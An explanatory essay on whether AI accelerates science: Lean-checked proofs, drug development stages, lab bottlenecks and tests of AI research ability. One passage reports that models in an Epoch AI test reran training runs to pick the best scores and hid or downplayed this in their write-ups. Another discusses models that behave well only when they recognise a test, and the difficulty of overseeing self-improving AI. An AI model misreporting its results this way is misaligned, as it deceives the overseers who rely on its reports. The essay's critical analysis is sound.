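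The proof took months to find, but a computer could check it in minutes, even though nobody fully understands it yet. A computer can't check a human-written proof this way. Torres reports that on the same day, Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis in a 940-page draft, and that within hours readers using AI had reported problems in it. Readers can sometimes reject a wrong proof that quickly, but they need much longer to confirm a correct one of that length.

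AI has also made it much easier to put a proof into a form that Lean can check. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, and Buzzard had been working on a Lean version of the proof. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete one, which Buzzard discussed in *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026). The theorem was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise. The code is 13 million lines long, and when Buzzard first tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Smaller proofs no longer need a company's help, and Taylor offers instructions that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own results.

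Other famous problems were solved that autumn. In September, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. According to Quanta Magazine, this work relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and there was a Lean version by the next day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts on his blog that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, again with Lean versions. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining a square table of numbers into a single number. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs, yet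 it takes vastly more arithmetic to compute for large tables.

djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Counterexamples, like the one to the Jacobian conjecture, are easy to check even by hand, but they made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. With Lean, a computer can check a long general proof as reliably as a single example, so counterexamples have less of an advantage for AI.

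Frequent successes do not show that AI is reliable unless the failures are also known. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI published ten results in August, it put the cost of each at under $2,000 but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) also complained that companies would not disclose their failures, which was one reason he saw no clear boundary between problems that AI can and cannot solve.

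A much larger release from OpenAI on 6 October gives some idea of the failure rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372, or around 9%. Some of those results covered only special cases. They very roughly estimate that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was about $1,000 to $11,000 per published result. That is still cheap for an open problem in mathematics, but only because somebody can pick out the good answers. If a mathematician had to spend weeks on each of 4,000 plausible proofs to find the few hundred good ones, the model would be far less useful.

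The October release also shows how errors can get through without a full check. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Buzzard found that of the 290 results with any Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. OpenAI had to withdraw three papers because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake Lean catches, and none of the three had Lean code. This could be chance, since more than half of the papers had no Lean code and three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

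Even Lean can only check whether a theorem is true, not whether it is important. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) observes that the number of new mathematics papers has doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that their value is difficult to quantify. Mathematics also suits AI in ways that most research doesn't, because its problems are exact, its literature is largely text, and it needs no equipment. So although the results of 2026 fit Hassabis's explanation very well, they can't show how much of the progress is due to easy checking and how much to these other advantages.

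### Is AI research easy to check?

Much of AI research is easy to check. A lab can measure how well a model predicts unseen text as soon as a training run ends, and it can time its code. A researcher studying duplicate web pages in training data can train two small models and compare their scores. A bug fix may be even easier to check, by seeing whether the failure stops. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

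Anthropic's best evidence comes from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Without those checks, Claude could save time by skipping part of the training. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

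Anthropic warns that this is not a real-world training speed-up, because the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Labs have already spent years optimising their own training code. AlphaEvolve saved 1% on the training of Google's models, which is a better guide to how much improvement remains in such code, although it was an earlier system. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. It shows Claude going from slightly worse than a skilled person to far better within a year, as one would expect on a task with a fast, precise score.

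Most experiments give noisier results, since two runs of the same training program can end with slightly different scores. Suppose agents try 1,000 changes to a training recipe, of which 10 really help, and the test detects all 10 but also passes 5% of the useless ones. About 60 changes pass, and only one in six of them is a real improvement. Testing those 60 again would leave the 10 real improvements and two or three false ones. But the most serious gap in the checks for AI research is that some changes help only small models, and repeating the test doesn't expose them.

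Anthropic ran into this problem in an experiment it published in April 2026. It gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

The experiment had a clear score. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. The score was the share of this gap that a method recovered:

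(result − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, so this is a much broader test than speeding up a piece of code. The comparison with the two researchers somewhat favors the agents, though, because two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours between them, a tenth of what the agents had. The difference between 23% and 97% is therefore not entirely due to skill, although at $22.50 an hour the agents would still be good value for a lab.

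People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric that turned a vague question into a number. And the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. The agents may have found methods that only suit small models, or they may have fitted their methods too closely to this particular score, which is a risk for anyone who spends hundreds of hours on one target. Either way, the 97% score was a less reliable guide to what works at full scale than it seemed.

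The experiment could be scored only because Anthropic knew the correct answers and hid them from the supervisor. It was meant to imitate people supervising a model that knows more than they do, but in that situation nobody would have the answers, so there would be no ceiling to measure against. Much of AI safety has this difficulty. A lab can count how often a model behaves badly in tests, but a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test would get the same score as one that always behaves well. Agents that trained a model to improve that score could produce either kind.

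AI could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research. Capability researchers can measure progress with prediction scores, running times and test suites, using large training runs as an expensive final check. Safety researchers can use similar measures for some questions, but for the most important ones a lab may not discover that its check was wrong until it has relied on the model. Anthropic expects that if AI built its own successors, people would mostly move to overseeing and verifying its work. It concedes that people may not be able to build and verify the tools they would need to tell whether each generation was becoming safer or more dangerous.

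## Physical experiments, robots and adoption

At Davos, Hassabis pointed out that scientists may have to test a new compound in an experiment before they know whether it works. Drugs are an extreme case, since the last test takes years of treating patients. He knows this case well from running Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company.

### From a design to an approved drug

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, called the target, and changing what it does. Chemists first look for molecules that attach to the target. They then repeatedly alter the most promising ones until one binds tightly, dissolves, reaches the right tissue and does not seem poisonous. That candidate goes through safety studies in cells and animals. If regulators agree, human trials follow. Phase I checks safety and dose in a small group, phase II is the first serious test of whether the drug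 helps patients, and phase III repeats that test in hundreds or thousands of people.

Steven Paul and colleagues, then at the drug company Eli Lilly, estimated the length and pass rate of each stage in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). Their figures are old, but they cover the whole process. The last column of the table is a judgment about what better AI could change.

| Stage | Typical length | Share that pass | What more intelligence could do |
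|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that bind | 1 year | 80% | Replace most physical screening with a computer search |
| Choosing and improving them | 3.5 years | 64% | Predict their properties, so that chemists make fewer |
| Safety studies in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | Reject toxic molecules earlier, though animals still need time |
| Phase I | 1.5 years | 54% | Pick safer molecules and better doses |
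| Phase II | 2.5 years | 34% | Pick better targets and patients, though the disease sets the pace |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | 70% | Allow smaller trials if the drug works very well |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 years | 91% | Speed up the paperwork |
| Whole process | 13.5 years | 4% | |

On these figures, about 12% of candidates that enter human trials become approved drugs. 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026) similarly puts a typical new drug at about ten years of work and a failure rate above 90%.

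AI helps most with the steps in the first two rows, which together take 4.5 years. If AI cut that time to zero, the whole process would still take nine years, so it would be only 1.5 times as fast.

Raising the pass rates could be worth more. Phase II eliminates the most candidates, often because a drug works on its target as intended but does little for the disease. If twice as many candidates passed phase II, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although none would arrive sooner.

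Some early evidence on pass rates comes from an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) of AI-discovered molecules in trials, cited by Dubach, a blogger who writes about a "Phase II wall". Between 80% and 90% of the molecules had passed phase I, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% had passed phase II, close to the usual rate. Few molecules had got that far, so the second figure is very uncertain. If both rates held up and the later stages went as in the table, about 22% of candidates entering trials would be approved. That would be a huge improvement for a drug company, but the trials would take as long as before.

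### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Isomorphic Labs grew out of AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The company's current system, IsoDDE, also predicts how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, which helps chemists decide what to make and test. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. Conventional screening tests between 100,000 and a billion molecules, out of perhaps 10^60 that could be drugs. 新智元 reports that IsoDDE can search this larger space in days, and that laboratory experiments have confirmed some of its designs.

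The company has been much slower to reach patients. According to AgentScout (2026), Hassabis said in 2024 that he expected the first trials to start by the end of 2025, and the company later moved the date to the end of 2026. In October 2026, 澎湃新闻 reported that several candidates for cancer and immune diseases were in the studies that regulators require before a human trial. The company still planned to apply for and begin its first trial by the end of the year.

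The trial had not begun by 17 November, when Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion. Hassabis said the money would help in "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, also describes the company as still trying to get from AI models to medicines in the clinic.

A one-year delay at one company is weak evidence about AI, since drug companies often miss their dates. The length of the remaining stages is more informative. If the first trial starts at the end of 2026 and each stage takes as long as in the table, regulators would approve the drug at the end of 2034. Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, so he presumably expects it years before his own company could sell a drug it designed in 2026.

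### More ideas than tests

Scientists in other fields report a similar problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

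Discovery can speed up even as the backlog grows. A laboratory that used to think of ten ideas a month and test eight might now think of thirty and test twelve. The extra ideas could also be worse. Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the study had not examined their quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

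Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions to estimate how much further AI could speed up research. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), AI used to the full could take over between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours on a new study, with a median of 38%. If researchers spent the hours saved at the median on further studies, they would finish about 1.6 times as many. The estimated gains are largest in statistics and computer science, which need little laboratory work and where output would roughly double. Even with complete automation, the increase in output in Anthropic's scenario would be limited to about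 sixteenfold.

AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them better. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He picked two himself, and Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist has better judgment than an expert. But if it does, laboratories could make more discoveries with the same lab space and staff. They would still have to run the tests, and a drug that works on liver cells in a dish may not work in patients.

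### Amodei's own list of limits

Amodei does not think intelligence can remove all of these delays. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five things that would hold back even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter":

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
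- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, trial requirements and people's habits all take time to change.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence can send a signal faster than light.

He still predicted that once powerful AI existed, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of major discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as gene editing or genome sequencing. He believes a lack of talent holds these discoveries back more than a lack of laboratory time, because the same few people often make them and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to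 realise they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

Amodei concluded that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He was very sceptical that it could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to happen in sequence and some will fail the first time.

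The tenfold figure does not fully support Amodei's prediction. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast while the rest continues as before, biology as a whole moves 5.5 times as fast. Five to ten years would then bring about 28 to 55 years of progress, around half of what he predicted. Amodei answers that everything else mostly follows from the major discoveries. But it can follow slowly. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and no regulator approved a treatment based on it until late 2023.

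His argument about clinical trials is stronger. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect size. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 400 patients in each group to detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, but only 25 to detect one of 0.8. Better drugs would therefore need much smaller trials, which are easier to fill and could finish sooner.

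These trials would not always finish much sooner, because some benefits take years to appear. Amodei's example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which took nine months to win approval. Those trials were fast partly because the vaccines worked so well and partly because so many people were catching the disease. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's, doctors would have to wait years for patients in the comparison group to become ill, unless an early sign reliably predicted the disease. Amodei hopes AI will develop better cell and animal models, or even simulations, that make some of this waiting unnecessary.

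Amodei and Hassabis are therefore closer on physical science than their exchange at Davos suggests. Amodei accepts that each experiment takes time, but he expects AI to run many at once and to need fewer of them. He assumes that a drug that works very well would take about a year from start to finish, whereas the table lists eight years for human trials and review alone. His prediction for medicine depends heavily on whether regulators and researchers can shorten the process that much.

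### Robots in the laboratory

Running many experiments at once takes a lot of labor, and robots could do some of it. Google DeepMind lists itself, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences among the companies investing in automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network. But in 2026 these laboratories are still expensive, at an early stage, and useful in only some fields. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that robots can mostly automate some chemistry experiments, but that work with animals is much harder to automate. Better robots also wouldn't shorten the time that cells take to grow.

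Robots also spread more slowly than software. A lab can start another thousand copies of a model on chips it already has, but somebody has to build and install another thousand robots. Robots are harder to train, too. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable collection of recordings of how hands and tools move.

Slow progress in robotics would delay AGI as Hassabis described it at Davos, but not Amodei's powerful AI, which could direct people to do the practical work, as a senior scientist does with graduate students. The number of skilled laboratory workers would then limit how many of the AI's ideas people could test.

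### Weak links and slow adoption

Physical experiments are one example of a more general economic problem. Most products require many different tasks, and doing one extremely well rarely makes up for doing another badly. A hospital with free and perfect diagnosis still needs nurses, beds and drugs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones, whose model of research growth describes the self-improvement loop, and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

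The size of the effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. Suppose σ is 0.5, and AI makes a set of tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks used to account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nobody moves to other work, output rises to

1/(1 − s)

times its old level. If s is 2%, the economy grows by only about 2%. If s is 50%, it doubles.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a model with weak links to US history and used it to project future growth. In their projection, automation accelerates growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration.

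One reply is that past automation may be a poor guide. Earlier machines took over narrow sets of tasks over many decades, whereas a model that could do most computer work would raise s very quickly. People would also move to the remaining tasks, which would relieve some of the weak links. This is a reasonable objection to the projection's dates, but physical work would remain a weak link and limit output until robots improve.

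Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, emphasise adoption instead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use the products well. Methods can improve every few months, but a hospital or court adopting them has to change its rules, staff training and habits, and has good reason to be careful. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet, but call it "normal" because they think its effects will probably take decades and that people can influence them along the way.

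People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electric motors, which had to be bought and installed. Nearly half of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use it every day. But using AI is different from reorganising work around it. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. That looks more like the early use of electric motors, when owners put them into factories designed for steam.

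### Which delays reach the loop

None of this has to slow down AI research, which doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or for hospitals to change their rules. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields "can close the entire loop in silico", meaning on computers. A lab also doesn't have to wait for customers to adopt its models. Anthropic handed most of its coding over to Claude in a little over a year.

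AI could therefore improve very quickly while its effects on medicine and the economy remained modest for years, so a lack of new drugs in 2030 would be weak evidence about whether Amodei was right about the loop. It would count against his predictions for biology, but only if powerful AI had already existed for long enough.

Delays outside the lab could still affect the loop indirectly, through labs' revenue as well as the supply of chips and electricity. Labs pay for chips partly with revenue from customers, so if businesses adopt AI slowly, labs may be unable to keep expanding their computing power unless investors make up the difference.

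Some skills may also require practice in the physical world. Google DeepMind says that current models have learned what scientists have written down but lack the craft that comes from years of practice, such as how to get a cell line to grow. Scientists can now write some of this down as instructions for their agents, but the rest may be hard to put into words. A loop that learned only from computer experiments could become superb at AI research but remain poor at experimental biology, in which case it would meet neither man's definition.

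## Whether AI can ask new questions and choose what to research

Slow laboratory work delays answers to existing questions. Hassabis also doubted whether AI could come up with new ones, a concern that applies even to research done entirely on computers.

The researcher who suspected that duplicate web pages were harming her model needs four different abilities. The first is solving a stated problem, such as writing a program that removes near-copies. The second is choosing the next experiment if her first comparison shows no gain, perhaps a stricter filter or a larger model. The third is choosing a problem, which she did before any of this when she decided that duplicates were more worth studying than other problems. The fourth is inventing a theory. She might one day explain why repeated text harms a model, and so explain results that nobody had connected before.

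The proofs of 2026 show how good AI has become at solving problems it is given. Hassabis's doubt is mostly about whether AI can invent theories. Amodei's feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, depends more on choosing problems and experiments, which AI researchers do every week.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed an Einstein test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries, then see whether it made the discovery itself.

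Published accounts differ on the cut-off year. Asia Business Daily (2026) quotes Hassabis as choosing 1911, with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, as the target. Zaruko's blog post *The Einstein Test* (2026) traces the proposal to an interview with Varun Mayya at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026. The transcript, IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), confirms that Mayya moderated a conversation with Hassabis there that day. Kanchwala also gives 1911. But 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) gives 1901, with special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, as the target. 程 also gives 1901, adds Einstein's other famous 1905 papers, and likewise dates the proposal to February. Hassabis may well have used both versions, since each cut-off falls a few years before its target theory, but only the 1911 version comes with a quotation and an identified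 interview.

The 1901 version is the better test of what Hassabis doubts, because the 1911 version supplies the question. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity, realised that a person in free fall feels no weight, and argued from this that gravity must bend light. A system that had read everything up to 1911 would therefore have his statement of the problem and his main clue, though it would still have to do the work that took him another four years. A system with a 1901 cut-off would know that Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light conflicted over how speeds add up, but hardly anything it had read would suggest that the mistake lay in the idea of time.

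An essay on 虎嗅网 argues that today's AI, if trained on texts from before 1901, would keep trying to repair the old physics. It draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who described "paradigms", the shared rules by which the scientists of a period decide what counts as a good question or answer. The model would get its sense of what is reasonable from the old texts, so even if it listed relativity among many candidates, it would not see why that one deserved years of work.

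Einstein learned his physics from much the same texts, so the essay's argument depends on a difference between how people and models learn. The essay says that models predict the most likely continuation of what they have read. That describes pretraining, but reinforcement learning rewards attempts that work, however unlikely they were. The point about recognising the right candidate is harder to answer. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts, and general relativity later gave that figure. An automatic check against it would reject many wrong theories. But in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall also got the right figure, just by changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to about 2.00000016. A system scored only on this check would have gained nothing by searching further once it had found Hall's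 formula.

A convincing pass would show that an AI system can produce a deep new theory from old knowledge, but not that it can do everything else a human mind can. Hassabis's reported comment that a pass "would be AGI" therefore claims more than his own definition of AGI supports. A failure would show less, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed.

The test would also be hard to run fairly. Scanned books often carry the wrong date, and later editions of old books have modern introductions and footnotes. In the later stages of training, developers would have to avoid examples written by anyone who had heard of relativity, or generated by a model trained on text about it. They could check for leaks by asking the system about the First World War, but a system that couldn't answer might still have been trained on a stray paragraph about curved space. If developers used only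 old texts, they would also have far less training data than modern models get, so the system might fail only because it had too little data.

The people running the test could also give the answer away. If the system wrote 10,000 theories and a physicist picked out the one that looked like relativity, the physicist would have supplied the judgment. To prevent this, the system would have to name its best theory before anyone looked at its output.

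### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI has run a much smaller test of the same kind, using a discovery so recent that the models could not have read about it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for the training that follows pretraining. Each model got the equivalent of 3,000 hours on one specialised chip and had no internet access. The technique had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI then compared any gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

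On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than these in their write-ups. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about one and a half points above the mean, even with no change to the method. In its log, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. A lab that had to check every such result by hand would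 lose much of the time it had saved by using the models.

A low score here could come from a lack of ideas or a failure to make a good idea work, and Epoch AI's later runs suggest that execution was part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after the SDPO paper and had apparently memorised some of it. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and dropped it after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of the three models matched the original gain. If a model can fall short even when it has the paper's text, 15% is a poor measure of Sol's originality.

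The test also has no human score to compare with the 15%. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and many researchers who set out to invent a method that good would also have nothing to show after 3,000 chip-hours. The test shows that these models could not reliably do this kind of research by themselves, but a typical human researcher might not have scored much better in one attempt.

### Six days with an open question

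*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that, unlike the search for a better training method, have no score to measure success. The study gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

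The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software the agents ran on. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its methodological choices "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no working signal existed.

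The agents' main weakness was choosing the next experiment. Their ideas were less of a problem, since both reviewers recognised their own early approaches in the agents' hypotheses. The agents tried their most ambitious idea first, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when they found nothing. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach again, although they finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

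AI reviewers, including one that could see only the finished paper, found many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have run better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as reliable.

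The experiment was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the scores were so low and AI reviewers found the same faults. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. However, the developers have since replaced the models used in both this experiment and Epoch AI's, and Owen and Bye think that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have.

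### Picking the next step

Anthropic has tested the choice of experiments more directly, using records of its own researchers working with Claude. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which they investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a point where the researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

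Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher had chosen poorly, so almost any alternative would look good by comparison. In the 127 cases Anthropic used to check its judge, where the researcher had chosen well, the model won only about 20% of the time.

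Taking the two figures together gives a rough idea of whether a lab should let the model decide. If researchers go astray at a share q of such moments, the model's suggestion is better in

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all cases. This reaches one half only when q is about 68%. If researchers go astray a fifth of the time, the model makes the better choice in 29% of cases. So unless Anthropic's researchers are wrong at more than two thirds of these moments, they should keep making the decisions. Most real decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly good, so the true figure could be quite different.

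The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments. The gain is only about 17 cases, but it took just five months. Anthropic calls it an early signal that models are getting better at the judgment that research needs. A model that is often right when a researcher is wrong could be a useful adviser before it is fit to take over, if the researcher can tell when to follow its advice.

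None of this tests whether AI can choose a problem, since people had already decided what each session was about. That choice is harder to score because a research programme may take years to produce results, and a model that has read the literature can easily propose something that sounds new but isn't. AI judges do not yet solve this. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the test's setup can produce very different verdicts on the same sort of question.

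### A discovery that may not have been new

Even experts may struggle to decide whether an AI's finding is original. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, together they searched for nearly 20,000 hours, about as many as one person works in ten years.

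*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. The Copenhagen team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

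If Anthropic is right about its data, the agents could still have found the system independently. Both groups were searching the DNA of living things, and two careful searches can find the same thing. In that case, the agents did well at something the Copenhagen biologists also thought worth doing. But Anthropic's reply does not address Mestre's suspicion. Somebody decided to look for systems like CRISPR, and that person may also have said what a promising one would look like. A complete record of the instructions, and of when and why an agent first picked out this system, would settle much of the dispute.

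It was also unclear whether the finding was important, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. The agents had found something that raises a good question, which is different from asking the question themselves.

### Continual learning and world models

Hassabis blames weaknesses in today's models on a few missing abilities, including continual learning. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says that AI has a "goldfish brain" because it can look things up on the internet, but this does not change what it knows. A model's weights stay the same after training ends. While it works, it can use whatever text is in its context, roughly its short-term memory, and an agent can leave itself notes. A June 2026 report on the Chinese site Sina quotes Hassabis as arguing that a longer context will not be enough, because agents also need to consolidate what they learn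 without forgetting what they knew. This is hard because adjusting a network's weights to fit new material tends to damage its older skills.

A researcher who has run two hundred experiments on training data develops a sense of which results to distrust, but could write down only some of what they know. An AI agent that starts each project with the same weights and a file of notes has only what was written down, which could matter a lot for its research.

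Evidence on whether models learn from practice has changed quickly. Epoch AI tests this by having models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a long and fairly obscure board game, because it wanted a game that they play badly at first but could in principle get better at. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported little evidence of any learning. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. Ten games are far less practice than a research career provides, and a model could improve that much by taking better notes. But if notes turn out to be enough, Hassabis's missing ingredient is less of a barrier than he thought.

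Hassabis also says that models can plan "over the short term" but not yet over the longer term (Mathrubhumi, February 2026). The agents that gave up on their best ideas within ten hours of a six-day project fit that description.

World models are another of his candidates. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks they are essential and that large language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. According to Kahn, LeCun argues that language models have done so well because "language is easy", while the physical world is not. They can pass the bar exam, yet there are still no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere a person can. He believes that acting sensibly requires predicting the results of one's actions, and that training on text cannot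 teach this.

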